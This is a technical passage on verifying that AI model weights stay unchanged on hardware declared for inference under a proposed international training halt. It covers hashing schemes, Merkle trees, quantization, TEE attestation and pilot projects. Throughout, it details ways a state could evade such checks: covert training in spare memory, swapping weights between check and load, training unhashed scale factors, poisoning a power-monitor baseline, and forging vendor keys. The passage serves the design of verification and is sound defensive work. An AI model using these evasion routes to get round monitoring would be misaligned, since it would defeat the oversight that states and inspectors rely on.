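# Attesting that model weights remain unchanged on hardware declared for inference

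## What the claim of unchanged weights is meant to show

Weight attestation is a proposed way to check compliance with an international halt on training advanced AI models. Under such a halt, states would stop making more capable models but keep running existing ones for users. Each state would declare that certain chips run only finished, approved models, and give its rivals evidence that the models on those chips never change. The idea relies on the fact that training changes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, while ordinary use only reads them.

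Those numbers are the model's weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes automated training processes that configure hundreds of billions of them, with no lines of code to debug when something goes wrong. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so operators usually split it across several accelerators (chips for AI computation, such as GPUs and TPUs). Each accelerator stores its share of the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory inside the chip's package.

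### What training and inference write to memory

A training step starts with a forward pass. The accelerator reads the weights and a batch of examples, computes the model's predictions, and keeps many intermediate results along the way. A backward pass then works through those results in reverse and writes a gradient, which holds one number per weight: how much the error would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. Last comes the optimizer, the update rule, which reads the gradient and overwrites the weights. In its simplest form the rule is

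w_new = w_old − η × g

where g is the gradient for the weight w and η is a small step size. Adam, an optimizer in wide use, also keeps two running averages for every weight and rewrites those too. A large run repeats the cycle thousands or millions of times.

Inference, the work of answering users, needs only the forward pass. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator reads the weights and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. It then writes new entries to the cache and outputs the token, but does not write to the weights.

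An arms-control agreement that restricts training but allows inference is hard to police because the same accelerators can do both. Inference needs far less communication between chips, as Shavit (2023) noted in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, but the owner of a well-connected inference cluster could still train on it. A ban on all AI computing would be easier to police, because an inspector can confirm that a machine is off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for any facility that inspectors control, and regard most finer-grained methods as ways of making it unnecessary. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, says that a treaty signed today would probably mean closing data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better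 tools would let the data centers turn back on. Evidence of unchanged weights is one candidate for such a tool.

### Prover, verifier and their instruments

Most later work uses the two roles set out in Shavit's paper. The prover owns the hardware and wants to show that it follows the rules, and the verifier checks whether it does. Inside one country, the prover might be a company and the verifier a regulator. Between countries, the prover is a state together with its companies, and the verifier is a rival state or an international inspectorate. Shavit models the prover as a "covert adversary", a party that may gain from cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. A verifier facing such a prover only has to make cheating likely enough to be detected. But Shavit also wants the system to hold up against government hacking groups that can attack hardware, software and supply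 chains.

No prover would let a verifier copy everything in memory, even though a copy could settle many questions. The weights are among the prover's most valuable secrets, and the KV cache holds users' private text. The proposals therefore rely on a few tools that reveal less.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data, often 256 bits long, that changes if any bit of the data changes. Two parties can compare hashes of a terabyte of weights without showing each other the weights. A commitment is a published value that binds the prover to some data without revealing it; a simple one is the hash of the data together with a secret random number. The verifier can later demand a check on part of the data and know that the prover has not swapped it since making the commitment.

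An attestation is a report, signed by hardware with its own key, that states what firmware, software or data the hardware has measured. Measuring a component here means hashing it before or while loading it. Attestations often come from a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, which is an isolated area of a processor designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. This protection may not hold when the operator is a state.

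An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour without altering the base weights. Companies use adapters to serve many variants of one model cheaply. A hash of the base model alone does not cover them.

### Four statements inside one claim

"The weights on this hardware have not changed" sounds like a single claim, but a state worried about secret training wants it to carry four separate statements:

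1. The approved weights are present on the declared chips.
2. Those weights did not change over a stated period.
3. Nothing else ran on the chips.
4. The outputs did not train a model elsewhere.

Hashes, attestations and protected memory provide direct evidence of whether the approved weights are present and unchanged. Even perfect evidence of both would not show that nothing else ran on the hardware, or that no one used the outputs to train another model.

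Suppose a server has two terabytes of accelerator memory and the approved model fills one. The operator can leave the approved copy alone and train a smaller model in part of the remaining space, and every hash of the approved copy will still match. The approved model can even take part in training without its hash changing. Low-rank adaptation, a common way of making adapters, uses the base model in every training step but freezes its weights and trains only a small extra set.

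The training also doesn't have to happen on the declared chips. A served model can generate rollouts (attempts at a task) that another machine scores and uses for reinforcement learning. It can also produce answers for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In both cases, the serving hardware is running inference. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of research suggestions from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes the need for better ways to bound how much capability a cheater could gain from distillation. So this gap remains open even for people who favour inference-only hardware.

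If a verifier could establish that the chips ran only approved inference, it would follow that the weights were unchanged, but the reverse does not hold. Unchanged weights are therefore the weaker finding, and probably the easier one to obtain. The finding is still useful because it rules out the most direct form of cheating, which is to keep training the served model in place. A cheater would have to use leftover memory and computing time instead, where verifiers can look for the activity with other checks.

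People who work on these systems also mostly keep the statements apart. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, lists as separate claims that certain computers do inference and no training, and that they run a specific model that has passed agreed tests. The firm adds that some verification tools serve several claims while others fit only one. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines the broader goal as showing that monitored computers are used only for inference from permitted models, and includes measures to account for undeclared computation alongside the checks on declared work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives the general reason, which is that the basic attack on almost any such limit is to do the prohibited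 thing with computing power that nobody effectively monitors.

Some of that computing power may lie outside the declared hardware, and none of the four statements covers a chip that its owner never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten treat ensuring that monitored facilities comply as a separate problem from tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company and attributed another 1.12 million to China, leaving 3.36 million with smaller or unknown owners. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a much more hopeful estimate from the AI Futures Project, that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI worked as an outsider, while the AI Futures Project assumes that two governments open the manufacturers'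 customer records. Even if the more hopeful estimate is right, evidence about weights on declared hardware covers only those of a country's chips that its rival already knows about.

### From Shavit's snapshots to the pilots of 2026

Shavit's 2023 proposal was meant to detect large training runs that break agreed rules, not to prove that weights stay the same. It used weights as evidence of what a chip had been doing. Firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in HBM, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The prover would have to match each snapshot to a record of the training that had produced it. The same evidence is easier to interpret on hardware declared for inference, because every snapshot should match an approved model. Shavit presented the design as a set of open problems and conceded that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

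Scher and Thiergart (2024) of MIRI, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered more methods and assumed a stronger opponent, a well-resourced state. One goal they examined was verifying that known computers are not being used for a large training run. In their main approach, a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier tests the register, partly by re-running some of the declared work. The data center then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. This checks whether anything else ran, which a hash of the weights cannot do. Scher and Thiergart also considered secure processors that would compare a chip's memory with its declared workload, and TEEs that would show that the evaluated model is the deployed one. They warned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a capable state, and judged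 that the vast majority of the approaches needed years of research and development. In their view, physical access, such as data center inspections, can often substitute for missing technology.

A 2025 report by Baker and co-authors covered similar material. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, it includes mechanisms on the chip, mechanisms off the chip and the re-running of declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) builds on the report's description of network taps, devices that record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. Taps are attractive because a verifier need not trust the prover's chips to report on themselves. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on MIRI's website, also makes taps the default source of evidence, with direct memory checks as an optional addition. Hashing the weights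 on the chip has thus become one of several components, and it has a secondary role in this draft.

Meanwhile, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI proposed an agreement that such tools would support. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current, safe applications. Verification is a key part of the framework because the parties do not trust one another.

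On July 9, 2026, the AI Futures Project released *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. *AI 2040* describes itself as primarily a recommendation, not a prediction. It calls for AI research to become public so that companies in several countries can advance slowly and in view of one another. Inspectors from each side would audit the other's licensed data centers. According to Lui, the plan puts inference-only verification before verified training. Restrictions on computing power are central to the plan. Larsen's best guess is that a tenfold cut in the compute available for AI research would slow an AI-driven surge in progress by a factor of about six, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8.

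*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that under Plan A, the activity of frontier training centers would become public, but data centers that serve customers would stay private. A verifier would therefore have to reach conclusions about the private machines without reading the data that passes through them, which favours the use of hashes and commitments.

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Published on July 28, it asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warned that automated AI research might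 outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a deliberate pace.

### What exists at the end of 2026

No treaty of this kind is in force. Hash functions are ordinary software, and Nvidia sells GPUs with a TEE mode under the name "Confidential Computing", but no one has combined these into a system that rival states rely on. Estimates of how close such a system is vary. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) said that states could verify, already or soon, how computing power is divided between training and inference. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology in Plan A would take one to two years to develop. The United Nations brief is hard to reconcile with Scher and Thiergart's more detailed survey, at least if "verify" means catching a state that is trying to cheat.

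The tools that come closest to showing what else ran on the hardware are prototypes. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 GPUs that combines network taps with recomputation, which means re-running a sample of recorded inputs to check whether they produce the recorded outputs. It is also working on wiping memory and analysing power use. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

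Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead measured the electric current that a GPU draws. A statistical model of permitted work, meaning idling and inference, flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even under five methods of disguise. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, ten thousand GPUs would set off more than a thousand false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. Kimpson also found a more serious weakness. An operator who secretly trains while the verifier records the permitted work can cause the monitor to treat training as normal.

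Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a cryptographic system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. The company suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. A verifier could confirm that an output came from an approved model without trusting the chip. But even if every response sent to users had a valid proof, the proofs would not show what the same chips computed between responses.

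## Hashing the weights, from the stored file to the copy in memory

To check that an approved model is still in place, a verifier compares a hash of its weights with an agreed value. The hard part is choosing which bytes to hash, because the copy a chip uses rarely matches the approved file.

### From tensors to a root

A model file consists of tensors, which are arrays of numbers, often several per layer. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) present a system that hashes models directly on the GPU. They explain that PyTorch, a common AI framework, keeps each tensor in one piece but scatters the tensors across whatever memory is free. Two runs of the same model can therefore place the same weights at different addresses, and a hash that read memory in address order would change even though the weights had not.

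The parties need a canonical format, an agreed rule for turning a model into one sequence of bytes. The format lists the tensors in a fixed order and gives each one's name, shape, number type (such as 16-bit floating point) and byte order.

The next step is to cut the sequence into blocks and hash each block. An ordinary hash function such as SHA-256 uses the result of each stage to compute the next, so a GPU's thousands of threads cannot share the work. Gan and Ghodsi give each thread its own block of 8,192 bytes instead.

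A Merkle tree then combines the block hashes into one value. The program joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. For four blocks, with H as the hash function and ‖ meaning "joined to":

root = H( H( H(b₁) ‖ H(b₂) ) ‖ H( H(b₃) ‖ H(b₄) ) )

Changing one bit of b₃ changes every hash above it, including the root. To prove that b₃ belongs to the model, the prover supplies b₃, the hash of b₄ and the combined hash of b₁ and b₂, and the verifier recalculates the root. A terabyte divides into about 122 million blocks, which form a tree 27 levels high, so the proof for one block needs 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. NVIDIA's *Improve Data Integrity and Security with Accelerated Hash Functions and Merkle Trees* describes ready-made GPU code for building such trees and proofs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and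 colleagues, 2026) uses a flatter arrangement, in which the GPU hashes all the chunks of a tensor and the CPU hashes the list of those hashes. This binds the data just as well, but a proof for one chunk needs the whole list.

Publishing the tree's root hash commits the prover to every block. To check the weights later, a program reads them again and either rebuilds the whole tree or hashes a random sample of blocks. A match does not by itself show that the bytes came from the accelerator's memory, since the prover could have hashed the file on disk instead. Ruling that out depends on who runs the program and signs the result.

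Sampling saves time, but how well it works depends on how much has changed. If k of N blocks differ and the verifier picks m at random, the chance of hitting at least one is about

1 − (1 − k/N)^m

Jin and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for blocks of recorded computation, and the same reasoning applies to blocks of weights. In their example, 100 of 1,000 blocks are bad, and ten checks find a bad one about 65% of the time. Continued training of the whole model is much easier to catch because it changes at least a few weights in nearly every block, so a few checks would be enough. If a cheater alters only one block in a thousand, the verifier must sample about 3,000 blocks for a 95% chance of detection. Reliably finding a single altered block among 122 million requires a full pass. The verifier must also keep its choice of blocks secret until the check begins, or the prover could restore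 the correct bytes in just those blocks.

### How long a full check takes

If n chips hold equal shares of a model of S bytes, and each hashes r bytes per second, a full check takes

t = S / (n · r)

With unequal shares, the chip with the largest share sets the time.

Published values of r vary widely. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) report that a single SHA-256 pass over the weights of Ministral-8B took 58.4 seconds on a server with an Intel TEE. At two bytes per weight, the model is 16 GB, so r ≈ 0.27 GB/s. For a 1 TB model on eight chips, each hashing at that speed, t = 1,000 / (8 × 0.27) ≈ 460 seconds, or almost eight minutes.

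Hashing in parallel on a GPU is far quicker. Gan and Ghodsi report that a CPU needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which was 8.6 GB in their tests, and that a workstation GPU ran the SHA3 hash function 269 times faster. If the 26 seconds were for SHA3, which seems likely, the GPU hashed roughly 90 GB/s, and the terabyte would take 1.4 seconds. NVIDIA advertises hundreds to thousands of gigabytes per second for its own hashing library. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) point out that no chip can hash data faster than it reads them, and they put the memory bandwidth of high-end GPUs at up to 3 TB/s. The upper part of NVIDIA's range is hard to reconcile with that limit.

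| Basis for the speed | r per chip | t for 1 TB on eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| Duddu and He, one sequential pass | 0.27 GB/s | 460 s |
| Gan and Ghodsi, parallel hashing on a GPU (derived) | 90 GB/s | 1.4 s |
| NVIDIA, a value within the advertised range | 1,000 GB/s | 0.13 s |
| Memory bandwidth limit in Spoczynski and Melara | 3,000 GB/s | 0.04 s |

On GPUs, then, speed is not a serious obstacle, and a check could run as often as the parties liked. Hashing may be slower on other accelerators. Gan and Ghodsi say that special-purpose chips such as Google's TPUs have to rely on hashing by the CPU.

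Memory space is a tighter limit. A terabyte across eight chips is 125 GB each, and an Nvidia H200 has 141 GB. The simplest version of Gan and Ghodsi's system copies all the tensors into one continuous buffer before hashing, which doubles the space needed and would not fit. Another version reads the tensors where they are, and needed 54 MB extra for GPT2-XL. At the same ratio, each of the eight chips would need about 0.8 GB extra. The copying version lets a block run from one tensor into the next, while the in-place version starts a new block with each tensor. The two versions therefore generally produce different roots for the same model, so an agreement would have to specify which one to use.

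### Why the bytes in memory differ from the file

When a model is too big for one chip, each chip usually gets a slice of every big matrix. If the file stores a matrix row by row and each of eight chips takes an eighth of the columns, every row is split into eight pieces, and hardly any block of the file exists intact on any chip. The chips can still hash their own slices in parallel and combine the results into one tree, as Spoczynski and Melara propose, but the root of that tree changes if the model moves from eight chips to sixteen.

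Serving software also repacks the weights. Kernels, the small programs that multiply matrices on an accelerator, run faster when the weights are stored in the order the hardware reads them, so the software rearranges matrices into tiles, merges several into one, or adds padding. This changes the weights' positions but not their values, and a routine software update can change the positions again.

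Quantization changes the numbers themselves. In a common form, a group of weights shares a scale factor s, and the software stores each weight w as a small integer:

q = round(w / s), so that w ≈ s · q

With s = 0.01, the weights 0.423, −0.908 and 1.271 become 42, −91 and 127. The chip multiplies these by s when it uses them, which gives 0.42, −0.91 and 1.27. Nobody can recover the digits lost to rounding, whereas a program can undo splitting and repacking exactly.

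### How two different models can share a hash

Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a bad hashing scheme lets someone create two significantly different models with the same hash, without breaking the hash function. This can happen if the scheme defines the sequence of values too loosely, perhaps to conceal the model's architecture, or takes the hash too early in the loading process, to allow for quantization.

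If the check comes before quantization, the loader can read the approved 16-bit file, report the correct hash, and then fill memory with 4-bit weights from another model. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, because the data can change between the check and the use. Spoczynski and Melara warn against this flaw at length, but the sample PyTorch loader in their paper reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, so someone could swap the file in between.

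Leaving the scale factors out of the hash is just as bad. In the example above, changing s from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles all three weights but leaves the stored integers, and any hash of them, unchanged. A trillion-weight model with one scale factor per 128 weights has almost eight billion scale factors, which is plenty for an operator to train without changing any integers.

A tensor's shape matters because the same six numbers can form a matrix with two rows of three or three rows of two, and these matrices do different things. Jin and colleagues flatten each tensor into a list before hashing it, and Gan and Ghodsi's copying version joins the tensors end to end. Neither procedure, as published, includes the shapes in the hash. This does little harm in ordinary use, because a separate configuration file supplies the shapes, but a verifier would also need a hash of that file.

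As an alternative to the Merkle tree, Gan and Ghodsi built a lattice hash, which adds the block hashes together. A sum is the same in any order, so they include each block's index when hashing it; otherwise, two blocks could be swapped without changing the result. However, their pseudocode for one variant uses the layer's number where the text calls for the block's, which would allow blocks within a layer to be swapped undetected. This is probably a notation error, but the same error in a treaty's technical annex would create a loophole.

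A safer rule is to hash the weights after the last program has modified them, to treat scale factors as tensors in their own right, and to build each block's hash from its full description:

block hash = H( tensor name ‖ shape ‖ number type ‖ block position ‖ bytes )

The format should also distinguish block hashes from the hashes of pairs higher up the tree, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a block of weights.

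### Connecting the converted weights to the approved file

If inspectors approve a 16-bit file and the operator serves a 4-bit version on eight chips, the verifier could approve a separate hash for each form, attest the conversion program, or recompute the conversion.

With a separate hash for each form, the verifier can compare the bytes in memory with a register and does not have to trust any conversion software. But the register can become very long. Three quantized versions, four ways of splitting the model and five releases of the serving software make 60 hashes for one model, and Spoczynski and Melara describe deployments with thousands of fine-tuned variants. The parties could shorten the list by having the hashing program read the weights in canonical order, wherever the chip stores them. Splitting and repacking would then not change the hash, so each model would need only three hashes,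 one per quantized version. But the verifier would have to trust the program's map of where each weight sits, and a false map could point to an untouched copy that the chip never uses.

Attesting the conversion program lets the operator change formats without asking for a new approval. The hardware measures the converter, hashes the input file and the output weights, and signs a statement linking them. The measurement has to cover every setting that affects the result, such as the rounding method and the number of weights per scale factor. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits, in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI design, stressed incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities, and lists feature flags, environment variables and start-up arguments among the things to measure. The method also depends on the hardware's signature, because a state that could forge it could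 attest to a conversion that never happened.

Recomputing the conversion depends least on the prover's hardware. The verifier, or a machine that both sides trust, repeats the conversion from the approved file and compares the hash of the result with the hash from memory. This works well for simple rounding, which treats each group of weights independently, so the verifier can recheck a random selection of tensors. Some quantization methods are harder to recheck because they run sample text through the model to decide how to round, and small differences in arithmetic between machines can then change a weight to an adjacent integer.

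Jin and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they re-ran parts of training and inference. They needed deterministic software and matching hardware to get bit-identical results. When they allowed for small numerical differences, inference in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, needed a tolerance wide enough to hide deliberate tampering with a model's intermediate results. With 32-bit numbers, the errors shrank by three to four orders of magnitude and the tampering was detectable. For weight conversion, it seems better to require an exact match and exclude methods that cannot produce one.

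A treaty should probably combine recomputation with a register. Inspectors would recompute each quantized version once, when they approve it, and only compare hashes in routine checks. Attested conversion would be a fallback for operators who change formats too often for inspectors to recompute every version.

### Signed files and verified volumes

Companies already use parts of this procedure for ordinary security. OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the stored file. A publisher hashes each file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so that users can check their downloads against it. Publishers can sign through Sigstore, a system that ties signatures to identities and records them in a public log.

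Spoczynski and Melara object mainly that such tools are slow, estimating that hashing on a CPU takes several minutes for 100 GB and can take tens of minutes for a model approaching a terabyte. A bigger problem for arms control is that model signing assumes an honest user who needs protection from a tampered file. Gan and Ghodsi likewise assume that whoever runs their check is honest, but a treaty verifier cannot assume this. A signed manifest would still be useful as the agreed record of the approved file, which inspectors need before they can approve any conversion of that file.

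dm-verity, a feature of the Linux operating system, goes a step further and protects a whole disk volume while it is in use. The volume is read-only and has its own Merkle tree, usually over blocks of 4,096 bytes, and the operator supplies the root when attaching it. Whenever software reads a block from the disk, the operating system hashes it, checks it against the tree, and returns an error if it does not match. For a terabyte of weights the tree takes up about 8 GB. It has only four levels, because each of its blocks holds 128 hashes.

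dm-verity checks each block as it is read from the disk, so the server can start loading without first hashing the whole terabyte. This also prevents the file from being swapped between the check and the load. But dm-verity does not cover the repacking and quantization that happen after the data leave the disk, or the copy in HBM.

### Memory errors

A one-terabyte model has eight trillion bits, and a single wrong one changes the root. Stray radiation or a worn component occasionally flips a bit in memory. Data center accelerators guard against this with error-correcting codes, extra bits stored beside the data that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit and usually detect two. Repaired errors do not affect the hash, because the hashing program reads the corrected value. A few errors will get past the code, though, so a verifier should expect some accidental mismatches across tens of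 thousands of chips running for months.

If the copy in memory is accidentally damaged, the operator can compare its new Merkle tree with the original from the top down, find the damaged block in 27 steps, reload its 8,192 bytes from the approved copy and record the event. Such damage looks very different from training. A flipped bit affects one block, and even a failing memory component affects a limited region, while training the full model changes almost every block. The verifier could therefore tolerate isolated faults at a rate consistent with the hardware's known reliability.

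That tolerance has to be narrow, because small edits can matter. Jin and colleagues tested two published attacks that edit only four layers of the model Llama-3.1-8B to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. An operator who could blame such an edit on faulty memory could evade the agreement. Requiring the operator to reload the approved bytes promptly after any mismatch mostly prevents this, because reloading removes the edit without harming an honest operator.

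### Keeping the weights secret from the verifier

A verifier can learn practically nothing about a terabyte of secret weights from a 256-bit root, because nobody can guess them all and test the guess. Jin and colleagues rely on this when they have a provider publish the hash of its base model before any customer signs a contract, while the weights stay private. Individual block hashes reveal more. By comparing them before and after an update, a verifier could see which layers had changed. It could also test guesses about predictable blocks, such as one full of zeros or one copied from a public model.

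The usual fix is to salt each block, which means hashing it with a secret random number, as in a simple commitment. Duddu and He note that the neighbouring hashes in a Merkle proof then reveal nothing about the values beneath them. But each new set of salts gives the same model a new root, so the verifier can no longer look the root up in a list of approved models. The prover could keep the same salts for as long as an approval lasts. Alternatively, a device that both sides trust could open the salted commitment in private and check the weights against the approved hash.

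Spot checks leak weights directly if the verifier sees the sampled blocks. A sample of 3,000 blocks is only 25 MB, but a new sample every day for a year would reveal about 9 GB, almost 1% of a one-terabyte model. Most developers would refuse to reveal that much. The blocks can stay private if the check runs inside hardware that outputs only a pass or a fail, but the verifier then has to trust that hardware.

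## How a chip reports what it has loaded, and what the report leaves out

Attestation is meant to let a verifier rely on a check that runs on the prover's own machine. The main commercial TEEs leave a model's weights out of the signed report by default, so companies that run private AI services add them with software.

### One attestation from start to finish

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) describes the procedure in detail. The service runs AI on users' encrypted messages, for example to summarise them, and is designed to prevent even Meta from reading them. It uses AMD CPUs and Nvidia H100 GPUs.

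Each AMD CPU contains a security processor with a unique secret fused into it. The security processor derives a signing key from this secret and the version numbers of its firmware. Updating the firmware changes the key, so a verifier can distinguish a CPU with outdated firmware from an updated one.

On the server, a program called the hypervisor creates virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The hypervisor can normally read everything in their memory, but in a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the CPU encrypts the memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. Before the CVM starts, the security processor hashes its initial contents: the boot firmware, the operating system's kernel, a small start-up file system, and the kernel's settings (its command line). The resulting hash is called the launch digest.

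The main file system and the AI software are not in memory at that point, so each stage of start-up has to check the next. The start-up file system, for example, contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks for a match before continuing. Some TEEs also have measurement registers, which record each component as it loads:

new value = H( old value ‖ H(component) )

In this process, called measured boot, software can add to the record but cannot set the register to a value of its choice. The final value therefore depends on every component loaded and the order in which they loaded.

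While starting up, the CVM also requests a signed report from the GPU. It compares the GPU's firmware and settings with Nvidia's reference values and shuts down if they do not match. If they match, the GPU's driver opens an encrypted channel, so the hypervisor can no longer read the data passing between the CPU and GPU.

The verifier, here the user's phone, then sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before. The CVM generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. It also compiles a bundle of evidence containing the nonce and records of what it has loaded since start-up. The security processor signs the hashes of the public key and the bundle, together with the launch digest. In the simplified notation of Duddu and He, an attestation is

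σ = Sign_sk( Hash(code), nonce )

where sk is the chip's secret signing key.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) reduces verification to three checks. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match an approved value, and the nonce must be the one the verifier just sent. To check an AMD signature, the phone follows a chain of certificates. AMD's root key, which is built into the phone's software, certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key. A state that obtained a vendor's signing keys could forge the whole report.

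If the checks succeed, the phone encrypts its messages so that only the holder of the CVM's private key can read them. A treaty verifier could use the same key to confirm that later answers come from the machine that produced the report.

### What the hardware measures and encrypts

AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX. Nvidia's GPUs have had a confidential mode since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

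| Hardware | What the report measures | What the hardware encrypts | Weights included by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | The CVM's initial contents and the firmware versions | The CVM's main memory | No |
| Intel TDX | The CVM's initial contents, plus anything software adds to four registers | The CVM's main memory | No |
| Nvidia Hopper | GPU firmware and settings | Traffic between CPU and GPU | No |
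| Nvidia Blackwell | GPU firmware and settings | Traffic between CPU and GPU, and between GPUs on systems that support it | No |

The CPU does not measure the weights, because they arrive from disk after boot, according to *Attestation Architecture* by Tinfoil, a company that serves AI models from CVMs. The GPU does not measure them either, because it treats them like any other data in HBM.

Meta lists two weaknesses of Hopper. The chip does not encrypt data stored in HBM or data sent over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. A model that spans several GPUs sends its intermediate results over NVLink, where someone with the right equipment could intercept them. Meta thinks the speed of these connections makes interception hard and says no equipment for it is on sale, but a state could build its own.

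Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt NVLink and is already in commercial use. NVIDIA says that Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode now run some of Apple's AI features. Google Cloud offers CVMs that combine a Blackwell GPU with an AMD CPU. NVIDIA advertises its newer Rubin systems as protecting a whole rack of CPUs, GPUs and NVLink connections, which would suit models too large for one server.

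Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform", available since the sixth generation of the chip, whose security the company calls comparable to that of a typical TEE. A separate security chip called Titan anchors the attestation, which covers the software from the first changeable code up to the operating system. But Google compares the result with internal reference values, and its own servers decide whether a machine passes. Outsiders can look up hashes of the server software in a public ledger. When the service launched in November 2025, Google said it also planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

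Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review this service. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report that the service protects well against a rogue employee. Google as a whole could still get around the protection by having its central scheduler, Borg Prime, approve modified software. They consider this unavoidable, since whoever designs the chip could always add a hidden channel. The protection may be good enough for users who worry about rogue employees, but a rival state would gain little from a report that only Google can check.

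Much less public information is available on Chinese accelerators. Huawei engineers published a design for a TEE on the company's Ascend accelerators in 2024, and the Chinese firm Hygon sells CPUs with a TEE derived from AMD's. This is not enough to conclude that the accelerators now in Chinese data centers can produce a report a foreign inspector could check. If they cannot, an agreement between the United States and China would have to rely on other evidence for those chips.

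### Adding the weights to the report

Tinfoil (2026) commits each machine to its weights before they load. The company stores the model on a disk volume protected by dm-verity, which checks each block against a hash tree as software reads it. Tinfoil writes the root of the tree into a configuration file and puts the hash of that file on the kernel's command line. The CPU measures the command line, so changing the model would change the launch digest.

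These checks make loading from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but the model runs at full speed once the weights are in GPU memory. Anyone can download a public model's files and recompute the root. If the model is private, customers can confirm that it has not changed since their last request, but not which model it is.

Meta instead adds the weights after start-up. Software in the CVM checks the model's hash against a signed proof that the hash appears in a log kept by Cloudflare, an outside company. The proof goes into the bundle of evidence, and the security processor signs the bundle's hash as part of the report. Meta can therefore change models without changing the launch digest, which is convenient for an operator that changes models often. Meta logs its models' hashes but keeps the models private. Inspectors using such a system would have to compute each hash themselves from a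 file they had approved, because a log entry shows only that Meta registered some model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) proposes a design in which the measured program is a generic loader that works with many models. The weights are stored encrypted. The loader sends its attestation to a key server, which checks it and releases the decryption key. The launch digest therefore identifies the loader but not the model.

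In this design, the key server holds the record of which model went where. A verifier that ran this server or could read its log would learn of every loading of an approved model. The paper also suggests keeping the server offline until someone needs a key, which would make unnoticed loading harder still. But the design is meant to protect weights from thieves, and it does not stop the operator from giving the loader another model with another key. For a treaty, the loader would have to refuse any weights whose key did not come from the verifier's server.

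Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced a service that has run some of Apple's AI features on the company's own servers since 2024. According to Apple's announcement, which ComputerBase reposted, a server's attestation includes all the code on it. Like Google's ledger, this provides assurance about code, but an arms-control verifier needs the same assurance about data, because the same code can run an approved model or a forbidden one.

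Bicakci suggests attaching the evidence to each answer. In this design, intended for agencies that use AI to assess grant applications, a TEE signs a record containing hashes of the application, measurements of the model and scoring rules, and the model's output. An auditor can then check which model produced a disputed score without seeing the model. Under a treaty, such records would let a verifier pick any answer and trace it to an approved set of weights, but they would not reveal work the operator did not record.

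### Launch state and running state

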